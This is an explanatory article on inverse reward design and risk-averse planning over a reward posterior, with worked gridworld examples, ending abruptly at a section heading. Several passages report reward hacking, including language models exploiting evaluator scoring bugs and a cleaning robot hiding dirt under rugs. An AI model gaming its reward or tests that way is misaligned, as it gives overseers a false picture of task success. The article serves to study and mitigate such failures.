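# Risk-averse planning over a reward posterior in inverse reward design

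## A robot meets terrain its designer did not foresee

Inverse reward design is a method for planning under uncertainty about a reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can reach, and a planning or learning algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Engineers often write these functions by hand and check them against the situations they can think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wants, since she may have written it badly. The agent uses this evidence to compute a probability distribution over the reward functions she might have meant, then picks a plan that does tolerably well even if one of the less favourable candidates is correct.

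In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a mobile robot, Rob, to reach a target (a pot of gold in the paper's drawing). She expects it to cross mostly grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrain types. She then uses the system's output in a reward function that rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises crossing grass. After she deploys Rob, it encounters lava.

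The perception system has no category for lava, so it returns a meaningless label, which the reward function turns into an arbitrary number. If that number happens to be high enough and the lava lies on the shortest route, Rob drives into it. A working lava detector would not help by itself, because Alice never specified a penalty for lava and the planner treats a missing penalty as zero. The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a more everyday example, in which a designer has clean roads in mind when she writes the reward and the car later drives too fast on snow.

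### The vocabulary

Researchers usually model a problem like Rob's as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for Rob, the cells of a grid), a set of actions (a step in one of four directions), a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function over states, and a horizon, the number of steps available. A policy maps the current state and time step to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the path that results from following a policy. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards.

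Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict themselves to linear rewards. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether the cell is grass. Summing each feature along a trajectory $\xi$ gives its feature counts $\phi(\xi)$, and the return of the trajectory is

$$r(\xi; w) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature. Suppose Alice writes +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, and leaves lava at 0. (These numbers are invented.) Rob can go straight, over four dirt cells and two lava cells, or take a detour over eight dirt cells. What she would have written, had she thought of lava, is a weight of −50.

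| Route | Dirt cells | Lava cells | Return with lava at 0 | Return with lava at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 2 | 6 | −94 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The weights with lava at 0 are the proxy reward, which the designer writes down, and the weights with lava at −50 are the true reward, which captures what she wants. The agent never observes the true reward, and Alice could not write it down either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, describes it as something the designer knows only implicitly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still uses both terms, and it models the true reward as a random variable, because the agent does not know it, and the proxy as an approximation to it.

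The training environment is the one the designer had in mind when she wrote the proxy reward, even if no learning algorithm ever ran there. The test environment is the one the agent is later put into, and it may contain things the training environment lacked. Alice's training environment has grass, dirt and a target, and the test environment also has lava.

Alice's proxy is uninformative about lava because every trajectory in the training environment has a lava count of zero. The lava weight therefore never affects the return. Weights of 0, −50 and +50 all lead to the same behaviour, so Alice could not have told them apart by testing her robot there.

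Bayesian inference makes this observation quantitative. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible true rewards before the agent takes the proxy into account, and the reward posterior is the distribution afterwards. Alice's proxy kept the robot off grass in an environment that had plenty of it, so candidate rewards that favour grass lose probability. If the prior treats the weights as independent of one another, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior, and just as wide. The agent therefore ends up uncertain about the terrain Alice overlooked and fairly confident about the terrain she considered, without being told which is which.

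### Side effects and reward hacking

Driving into lava is a negative side effect, the term *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses for harm that follows when a designer rewards one task and leaves the rest of the environment out of the reward. In its example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but she would also need penalties for shorting sockets, damaging walls and disturbing anything else in the robot's way, and she may not be able to list them all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes the broader claim that any model of a complex real-world setting, whether handwritten or learned, leaves something out.

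In reward hacking, the reward does include a term for what the designer cares about, but that term measures a proxy, and the agent finds a way to increase the proxy without achieving what the designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, but the agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) later used this case to show how an intermediate reward can change which behaviour is optimal.

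Newer systems have the same problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents language models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the evaluator's scoring code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a learned reward model that scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins, and the models trained on it began mentioning goblins.

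A proxy reward can score bad behaviour as highly as good behaviour. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty cells, where a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor rewards the robot by counting the cells that do not look dirty. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used rugs averaged 24.0 on the sensor's count and delivered no dirt to the bin. A policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. When Osei trained a neural network on the sensor reward, using one fixed layout, it finished with a count of 23 and no deliveries.

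In a linear reward, side effects and reward hacking can both arise because the training environment leaves some weights undetermined. In the lava case, the training environment contains no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on behaviour there. In the boat race, suppose that points and winning rise together on every course the designer imagines. Then only a combination of their weights affects behaviour, and she can put all the weight on points without seeing anything wrong. The division of weight starts to matter on a course with a loop of targets, where the boat can keep collecting points without winning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model reward hacking along these lines, with features that agree in the training environment but differ in the test environment.

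That account covers only reward hacking through loopholes the designer did not foresee. If Osei's designer had known about the rugs and carelessly written the same sensor reward anyway, an agent doing inverse reward design would have no reason for doubt. The method assumes that the proxy produces roughly good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so the agent would infer that she was content with rug-covering.

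### Two routes to caution

An agent with a reward posterior can choose the plan that does best under the worst reward it considers plausible. Suppose we take three candidate lava weights from the posterior in Alice's case, −50, 0 and +50. The straight route returns −94, 6 and 106 under them, and the detour returns 2 each time. Worst-case planning compares the lowest returns, −94 and 2, and sends Rob round the lava. Maximizing the mean return would send him through it, because the straight route averages 6. Uncertainty about the reward therefore makes Rob avoid the lava only if the planner is also risk-averse. But a worst-case planner would avoid the lava even if the third candidate were correct and lava were as valuable as gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

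*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the related problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations, includes a gridworld with the same choice and numbers from an actual inference. The learner starts out knowing every tile's reward almost exactly, except for one tile whose prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that plans on the posterior mean crosses the unknown tile, because crossing has an expected value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

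Planning against the worst case does not require a posterior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lets the true reward be any function that keeps a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the agent against the worst function in that set. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case reward than those from an earlier method, ORPO, though they were trained to optimise that measure.

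The other route to caution keeps the proxy reward and subtracts a penalty from it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals of this kind. With $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward, the agent maximises the sum over time of

$$\tilde r(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is a baseline, the state that some default or safe behaviour would have led to. The function $d$ measures how far $s_t$ is from $b_t$, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how strongly the agent is penalized for that distance. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the agent optimizes the proxy reward as written.

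In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues use two tasks to explain the penalty weight. An agent walking across a room should spend a few extra steps to avoid breaking a vase, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, though both kinds of breakage are irreversible. A weight in the right range makes the penalty larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large reward for the omelette. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalize changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They loosely interpret the weight, $\lambda$, as the designer's belief about how far wrong her reward might be. On that reading, the designer gives a single number for what inverse reward design tries to infer feature by feature.

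The safe baseline also depends on the task. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

Whether a penalty would keep Rob out of the lava depends on $d$. A measure of how much the robot disturbs its surroundings might be close to zero, since the lava would barely change. A measure of how many states the robot can still reach, like the one Krakovna and colleagues use, would show a large loss, because a wrecked robot can reach none. Neither measure depends on what Alice's training environment contained, so the penalty applies at the same rate to changes in things she thought about for weeks and things she never imagined.

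A designer who already knows what can go wrong can write a much narrower penalty. Osei subtracts 2 from the reward whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The retrained agent used no rugs and delivered two of the four units, with the same sensor count of 23 as before. This penalty targets exploits already identified, so it offers little to a designer in Alice's position. It also does not account for the whole gain, because Osei mixed demonstrations of honest delivery into the training data. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, and the number of deliveries fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent.

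Amodei and colleagues listed both routes in 2016, a year before inverse reward design, as an "impact regularizer" and as "reward uncertainty". They noted that an agent uncertain about its reward also needs a baseline, because the idea that a random change is more likely to be bad than good assumes some state to measure the change from. The choice of baseline also matters in worst-case planning, where it can decide which plan the agent picks.

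## From the written reward to a distribution over true rewards

Worst-case planning needs a posterior to work on, and to compute one the agent needs a model of how Alice came to write the reward she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build theirs on the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formalised in 2010. The problem has four parts:

- the true reward $r^*$, with weights $w^*$;
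- a world model $\tilde M$, meaning a Markov decision process without its reward function (here, the training environment);
- a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
- an agent model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$, the probability that the agent follows trajectory $\xi$ in $\tilde M$ when she gives it the proxy weights $\tilde w$.

The designer tries to pick a proxy reward that leads the agent to behave in ways that score highly on the true reward. In the 2010 version of this problem, the agent was limited, and a designer could sometimes get better results by giving it a reward other than the one she cared about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead focus on the limitations of the designer, who makes mistakes when choosing the proxy.

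In inverse reward design, the agent has the proxy, the training environment, the set of possible proxies, the agent model, and a space $\mathcal R$ of possible true rewards. It has to infer which rewards in $\mathcal R$ would have led a designer to write this proxy. The agent therefore needs a record of the environment the designer had in mind, which engineers don't usually provide with a reward function.

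### The likelihood

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. As a formula,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score, under the true weights $w^*$, of the trajectories $\xi$ that the agent produces in the training environment when given the proxy $\tilde w$. The designer rationality $\beta$ multiplies this average inside the exponential. If one proxy's behaviour earns one more unit of true reward on average than another's, the designer is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to write the first proxy.

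The true weights are the same for every trajectory, so they can move outside the expectation. The expectation is then $\tilde\phi$, the expected feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and the exponent becomes $\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$. Alice's numbers therefore affect the exponent only through the behaviour they cause. A proxy with grass at −3 and one with grass at −300 are the same evidence if both send Rob along the same route.

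Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the agent with the maximum entropy distribution, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return under the proxy. Under this model, Alice expects the robot to usually take good routes and occasionally take a slightly worse one.

At $\beta = 0$ the designer writes proxies at random, and as $\beta$ grows she increasingly favours the best ones. Psychologists and economists also use this exponential form to model human choices, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a reason for it. Suppose we know only that a person's choices earn, on average, within $\epsilon$ of the best available reward. The maximum-entropy distribution over her choices, which assumes nothing further, is then exponential, and a larger $\epsilon$ gives a smaller $\beta$. The paper uses the same form for demonstrations,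 comparisons between two trajectories and switching a robot off. Only the options the person chose from, and the robot behaviour each option stands for, differ from case to case.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* models the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. Under that assumption, knowing the environment would not change how an agent should interpret the proxy, whereas in inverse reward design the interpretation depends heavily on the training environment.

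### The posterior and its normalising constant

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior $P(w)$. But the likelihood above is stated only up to a factor, and that factor depends on which true reward we are considering, so the agent has to put it back:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi')\,d\tilde w'.$$

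The integral runs over every proxy $\tilde w'$ that Alice could have written, and $\tilde\phi'$ is the vector of expected feature counts that each proxy would have produced in training. The numerator measures how good the behaviour she obtained is if $w$ is the true reward, and the constant $\tilde Z(w)$ measures how good the behaviours she could have obtained are under the same $w$.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the constant is needed. In Alice's training environment, Rob can take a detour over six dirt cells or a shortcut over two dirt cells and two grass cells. Half of the proxies she could write lead to the detour and half to the shortcut, and she writes one that leads to the detour. Each dirt cell is worth −1. Each grass cell is worth −3 if she dislikes grass, or −1 if she minds it no more than dirt, and $\beta$ is 1.

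| True grass weight | Return of detour | Return of shortcut | Numerator | Constant | Likelihood of a detour proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −6 | −8 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.0025 | 0.0208 | 0.12 |

The numerators are identical because the detour touches no grass. All the evidence that Alice dislikes grass comes from the shortcut she passed up, which enters only through the normalizing constant. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 88% to 12%. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it would be 73% to 27%, and with $\beta$ at 2 it would be 98% to 2%.

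The constant also stops the agent from favouring a reward just because its values are large. Raising the bonus for reaching the target by 100 multiplies the numerator by $e^{100}$. Both routes reach the target, so the constant grows by the same factor and the increase cancels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand the sentence "some of the apples are red". A listener takes it to mean that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's proxy likewise gets part of its meaning from the proxies she could have written but didn't. The inference therefore depends on $\tilde{\mathcal R}$, the set of proxies she chose from, which nobody observes directly. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about this set can make the inferred reward worse. If Alice had only considered proxies that lead to the detour, her choice would carry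 no information about grass, and an agent that assumed she had considered others would wrongly conclude that she dislikes it.

The value of $\beta$ is another guess. It appears in the posterior only multiplied by $w$, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling every candidate weight. A value such as 1 therefore means little until the prior fixes the scale of the weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* recommends in its appendix tuning $\beta$ to the application, since too low a value makes too little use of the evidence and too high a value leads to overfitting.

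### Two ways to approximate the constant

The integral is impractical to compute exactly when the set of possible proxies is large, because the agent must solve a planning problem for each one. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

One draws $N$ random weight vectors $w_0, \dots, w_{N-1}$ and replaces the integral with a sum:

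$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_i).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector of feature counts from optimising $w_i$ in the training environment, and $\phi_w$ is the vector from optimising the candidate $w$ there. A PDF copy of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues misprints the first term as $w^{\top}\phi_w$, without the exponential. The HTML copy has the exponential, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) has it in every term. Without the exponential, the estimated constant and every probability computed from it would be negative in the grass example, where $w^{\top}\phi_w$ is −6 or −4 and the exponentials in the other terms are around 0.01.

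Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that including the candidate's own term helped empirically, but they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a small random sample may contain no proxy that leads to good behaviour under a particular $w$. The constant for that $w$ would then be too small, making $w$ look far more probable than it is. The extra term ensures that the comparison includes the behaviour that is optimal under $w$.

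The other approximation borrows its constant from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The maximum entropy version of that method assumes that a demonstrator with reward $w$ produces trajectory $\xi$ with probability $\exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))$ divided by the integral of the same expression over all trajectories. Now suppose that the agent had seen $\beta$ separate demonstrations, with average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. Multiplying their probabilities gives

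$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \left(\int_{\xi}\exp(w^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta},$$

to which the prior attaches as before. The agent plans with the proxy in the training environment, notes the feature counts, and then proceeds as if a person had demonstrated that behaviour $\beta$ times. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

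The two constants compare Alice's result with different alternatives. The sampled constant uses behaviours that some proxy would produce, and it counts a route many times if many proxies lead to it. The borrowed constant counts every trajectory once, including clumsy ones that no sensible proxy would produce. Using it therefore answers a slightly different question, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find the substitution surprising, because they assume a proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

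### What a shift of the features leaves unchanged

Engineers choose the zero point of a feature arbitrarily. One may record the number of grass cells on a route, and another may record that number minus some quota. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, under either normalizing constant, adding a fixed vector $\phi_0$ to the feature counts of every training trajectory does not change the posterior.

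Adding the same amount to every trajectory's return does not change how the trajectories rank, so the agent behaves as before and $\tilde\phi$ becomes $\tilde\phi + \phi_0$. This multiplies the numerator by $\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_0)$. It also multiplies every term in the integral by the same factor, which comes outside the integral and cancels the one in the numerator. With the borrowed constant, the integral is multiplied by $\exp(w^{\top}\phi_0)$, and raising it to the power $\beta$ gives the same factor, which cancels again.

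So an arbitrary choice of zero point cannot change what the agent believes about Alice, provided all trajectories have the same number of steps, as they do in the paper's fixed-horizon problems. Adding a constant to each state's features then shifts the total for every trajectory equally. If the episode ended when Rob reached the target, the shift would be larger for long routes than for short ones, and the optimal route could change. Even when the posterior does not depend on the zero point, a worst-case planner can still be sensitive to it.

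### Four possible weights for lava

The same cancellation applies to any feature whose count never varies in training. Suppose Rob knows that each dirt cell is worth −1 and, before the inference, considers lava weights of +2, 0, −1 and −5 equally likely. Since no training trajectory touches lava, its weight contributes a factor of $\exp(0) = 1$ to the numerator and to every term of the constant. The likelihood of Alice's proxy is the same for all four weights, so each still has a probability of one quarter after the inference.

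If Rob later avoids lava, it is because someone included −5 in the prior. If the prior covered only +2, 0 and −1, the same proxy and the same mathematics would give Rob hardly any reason to avoid lava, since the worst possible weight for lava would be −1, the same as dirt. The average of the four weights above is also −1, so an agent that planned on the average would treat lava and dirt as interchangeable.

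The prior can also make evidence about one terrain informative about another. Suppose that, under the prior, Alice either dislikes everything other than dirt (grass −3, lava −5) or is indifferent to terrain (grass −1, lava −1). In the small grass example, the detour raised the probability of the first attitude from 50% to 88%, and under this prior it would raise the probability of −5 on lava by the same amount. Whether this inference is sensible depends on whether the prior links the two terrains correctly.

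### More proxies

The four probabilities would change if Alice wrote a proxy for an environment with lava in it. In the earlier example, Rob can go straight over four dirt cells and two lava cells or take a detour over eight dirt cells. If Alice writes a proxy for this map that sends Rob on the detour, $\beta$ is 1, and each route results from half the proxies she could write, the posterior changes as follows.

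| Lava weight | Probability before | Return of straight route | Return of detour | Likelihood of a detour proxy | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 25% | 0 | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 25% | −4 | −8 | 0.018 | 1.6% |
| −1 | 25% | −6 | −8 | 0.12 | 10.5% |
| −5 | 25% | −14 | −8 | 0.998 | 87.9% |

Ratner and colleagues turned this into a way of designing rewards. Ordinarily an engineer tunes one reward until it works in all her test environments at once, and a change that repairs the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In independent reward design she writes a separate proxy for each environment and ignores the rest. The agent assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so it can multiply the likelihoods:

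$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w_{1:n}, \tilde M_{1:n}) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i).$$

"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" (2018) samples candidate rewards from this posterior and, unlike "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), plans with the mean of the samples. The paper notes that this ignores the remaining uncertainty. It aimed to make rewards easier to write and did not use risk aversion.

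The researchers tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 30 participants moved sliders to set the weights for five gridworld maps, once with all the maps together and once with each map separately. The researchers chose the true reward themselves so that they could measure success, and showed participants the route it produced, which participants then tried to reproduce. The measure was regret on 100 new maps, meaning the true return that a plan loses compared with the best possible plan. A second study with 60 participants used a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over both studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than designing jointly, and participants rated it easier.

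That comparison mixes two changes, because the robot used the joint reward as written while the separate proxies went through Bayesian inference. Ratner and colleagues therefore also applied the inference to the joint reward, treating it as one observation about all the maps. This lowered the joint reward's regret, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies. In the gridworld study, every participant designed separately first and so had practice when designing jointly, which put separate design at a disadvantage. A more serious reservation is that participants knew exactly which behaviour they were aiming for. Real designers often do not, and Alice's problem arises in a situation she has not pictured at all.

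Further gridworld studies tested when the advantage holds. It was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per map, or all five, the methods performed about equally. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in every case. People finished faster on maps where a larger set of rewards produced the desired route, because more slider settings worked, but the inferred reward then did worse on new maps. The agent learns little from such easy maps, and a map without lava is the extreme case.

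Someone still has to think of putting lava on a map. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose the next environment. It samples candidates and picks the one where it expects the designer's next proxy to reduce its uncertainty the most. They tested this on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane, with a reward of six features. With simulated designers, the environments chosen this way led to lower regret than random ones or ones that a simple formula rated as difficult. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward made the car crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own university, the method also led to the fewest violations of driving criteria such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The robot can only propose a map with lava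 if one is among the candidates, and He and Dragan caution that the method works best when the candidates cover everything the car will meet after deployment.

### Questions about rewards she would never choose

Even when a feature is present, the designer's final proxy may reveal little about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid a night flight. Her flight-booking assistant first books a \$6 flight with a layover, so she adds a penalty for stops, and it then correctly chooses a \$7 nonstop daytime flight. She never adds a penalty for night flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Inverse reward design learns from her final reward that the \$7 flight is the best on offer, but not how she ranks the others.

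The remedy is to restrict her choice of rewards. The agent offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to an \$8 daytime flight and the other to a \$6 night flight. She would want neither in practice, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying at night. After each answer the agent updates its posterior with the usual likelihood. The normalising constant now takes little compute because it sums over only the few rewards in the question. The agent chooses the question it expects to be most informative about the true reward. Some questions offer a short list of rewards, and others fix most weights and ask her to set one or a few.

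The 2018 experiments used simulated designers who answer according to the likelihood with $\beta$ at 0.5, and measured regret in 100 new environments for an agent that plans on its posterior mean. One domain had 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. The baseline was full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from all the proxies at once, repeated to get the same number of answers. Full inverse reward design did better on the first question, but after as few as five, small questions led to lower regret, even when the agent chose them at random. By then, an agent using full inverse reward design has mostly learned which behaviour is best in the training environment, so asking for it again adds little. Small questions chosen for how informative they would be did much better than random ones.

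None of this helps with lava, because lava is missing from the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* states that its method cannot infer the weight of such a feature, so Alice needs a new environment before a question can help.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human comparisons of pairs of trajectories to learn a correction that is added to a written proxy reward. Where the proxy already ranks a pair as the person does, a penalty keeps the correction close to zero, on the assumption that the proxy's rewards for those trajectories are sound. Inverse reward design does not make this assumption, since a proxy with a wrong weight can still rank a pair correctly. The algorithm guards against this by weakening the penalty during training.

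An agent can also combine proxies, comparisons and corrections in one posterior. Jeon and colleagues point out that if each piece of evidence is independent of the others given the true reward, the agent can multiply the likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues do for several proxies.

### Where the model can go wrong

Multiplying in this way is safe only if the designer's errors are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic bias. Suppose Alice mistakes lava for harmless red clay and writes a proxy that sends Rob straight across. By the table above, that proxy favours a weight of +2 over −5 by about 400 to 1. If she writes another for a similar map, the agent multiplies the odds to about 160,000 to 1 and becomes surer of the wrong answer, though she has only repeated her mistake.

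The true reward must also lie in or close to the space the agent considers. If the true reward for lava is −50 per cell, the proxy in the table will move the agent's estimate towards −5, and no amount of similar evidence will move it past −5. An agent certain of −5 would go round the lava on that map, but it would cross two lava cells if that avoided twenty extra cells of dirt, since −10 is better than −20.

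Linear rewards make such gaps likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, where probably no weighting of the three colours represents what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* kept the questions linear but let the true reward include hundreds of products of pairs of features. The agent still learned to perform well in new environments. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also linear, its posterior became narrow but its regret stayed high. A narrow posterior therefore does not prove that the agent has found the true reward, and a risk-averse planner, whose caution depends on the posterior's width, would not have been very cautious in this case.

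A wider space helps only if it includes whatever the designer cares about. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), analyses a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders and may disobey them when it expects to do better. If its model omits something she cares about, the robot still has a positive probability of taking a worse action than it could, however long it learns.

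## Choosing the plan that does best under the worst reward

Rob now has a posterior but no route. It considers lava weights of +2, 0, −1 and −5 equally likely, and it knows that each dirt cell is worth −1. An obvious rule is to take the route with the highest average return over the posterior. With a linear reward, this is the same as planning with the average weights:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_w\left[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right] &= \sum_w P(w)\,w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\\ &= \Big(\sum_w P(w)\,w\Big)^{\top}\phi(\xi) = \bar w^{\top}\phi(\xi).\end{aligned}$$

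The feature counts $\phi(\xi)$ depend on the route and not on the weights, so they factor out of the average over the posterior. The planner therefore uses only the posterior mean $\bar w$ and ignores the spread. A lava weight that is certainly −1 leads to the same plan as one that is equally likely to be 99 or −101. With a non-linear reward, the planner would average each state's reward instead of the weights, and would still ignore the spread. These results assume that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

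Suppose Rob can go straight, over three dirt cells and one lava cell, or take a detour over seven dirt cells.

| Route | Lava +2 | Lava 0 | Lava −1 | Lava −5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1 | −3 | −4 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

An agent that maximises expected reward compares −4 with −7 and crosses the lava. A worst-case planner compares −8 with −7 and takes the detour. In symbols, the agent samples a set of weight vectors $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and solves

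$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

This planner will still cross lava if the alternative is bad enough. If the detour crossed nine dirt cells, it would return −9 and Rob would go straight. In effect, the planner gives a lava cell the lowest weight in its sample, here −5, the same as five dirt cells.

The same rule can protect against reward hacking. In the boat race, the posterior leaves it uncertain whether the designer cares about points or about winning. As an illustration, suppose the agent samples one reward that counts only points and another that counts only winning. Circling the targets returns 30 under the points reward and 0 under the winning reward, while finishing the race returns 10 under each. An agent that maximises the average return would circle the targets, since 15 is more than 10, but one that maximises the worst-case return would finish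 the race, since 10 is more than 0.

### One worst case for the route, or one for every step

The formula above applies a single worst reward to the whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe a version with a separate minimum at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(s_t).$$

Suppose the agent has sampled two rewards. The first gives −5 for lava and 0 for ice, and the second gives 0 for lava and −5 for ice. A path that crosses one cell of each returns −5 under both rewards, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is −5. A planner that takes the minimum at each step scores the same path −10, because it uses the first reward for the lava and the second for the ice. If a detour that avoids both terrains returns −7 under either reward, the trajectory-wide planner crosses the lava and ice, while the per-step planner takes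 the detour.

The per-step planner guards against a reward under which lava and ice are both bad, although neither sample is like that. Its estimate for a route is never higher than the trajectory-wide minimum. Whether the extra caution is useful depends on how the posterior links the two terrains. If the evidence showed that exactly one of them was harmful, a loss of 10 could not happen, and Rob would take unnecessary detours to avoid it. The trajectory-wide planner lets good and bad cells cancel. If one reward has lava at −5 and ice at +5 and the other has lava at +5 and ice at −5, the path returns 0 under both, so the planner treats it as risk-free.

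The per-step minimum is easier to plan with because it is an ordinary reward function, with one fixed number for each state. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) computes that number for the cells of a 12-by-12 grid and uses it as the reward in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. The minimum also equals the expected reward minus a penalty. The mean lava weight is −1 and the minimum is −5, so the penalty is 4 for each lava cell and 0 for dirt, whose weight Rob knows. The spread of the sampled rewards determines the size of the penalty, so the designer doesn't set it.

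An ordinary planner cannot handle the trajectory-wide minimum, because a step's effect on that minimum depends on the steps before it. In the earlier example, one reward makes ice worth −5 and lava 0, and the other reverses these values. If Rob has crossed one ice cell and must cross another cell of ice or lava, choosing ice would lower its worst case to −10, while choosing lava would keep it at −5. If it had crossed lava earlier, ice would be the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the problem is no longer equivalent to a Markov decision process, and they point to a linear programming method that can solve it.

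Methods of that kind may return a random mixture of routes. Suppose Rob tosses a coin to choose between crossing one lava cell and crossing one ice cell. The expected return is −2.5 under each reward, while either cell alone has a worst case of −5, so the mixture looks safer. But Rob still crosses one of the cells and loses either 0 or 5.

### Where zero lies

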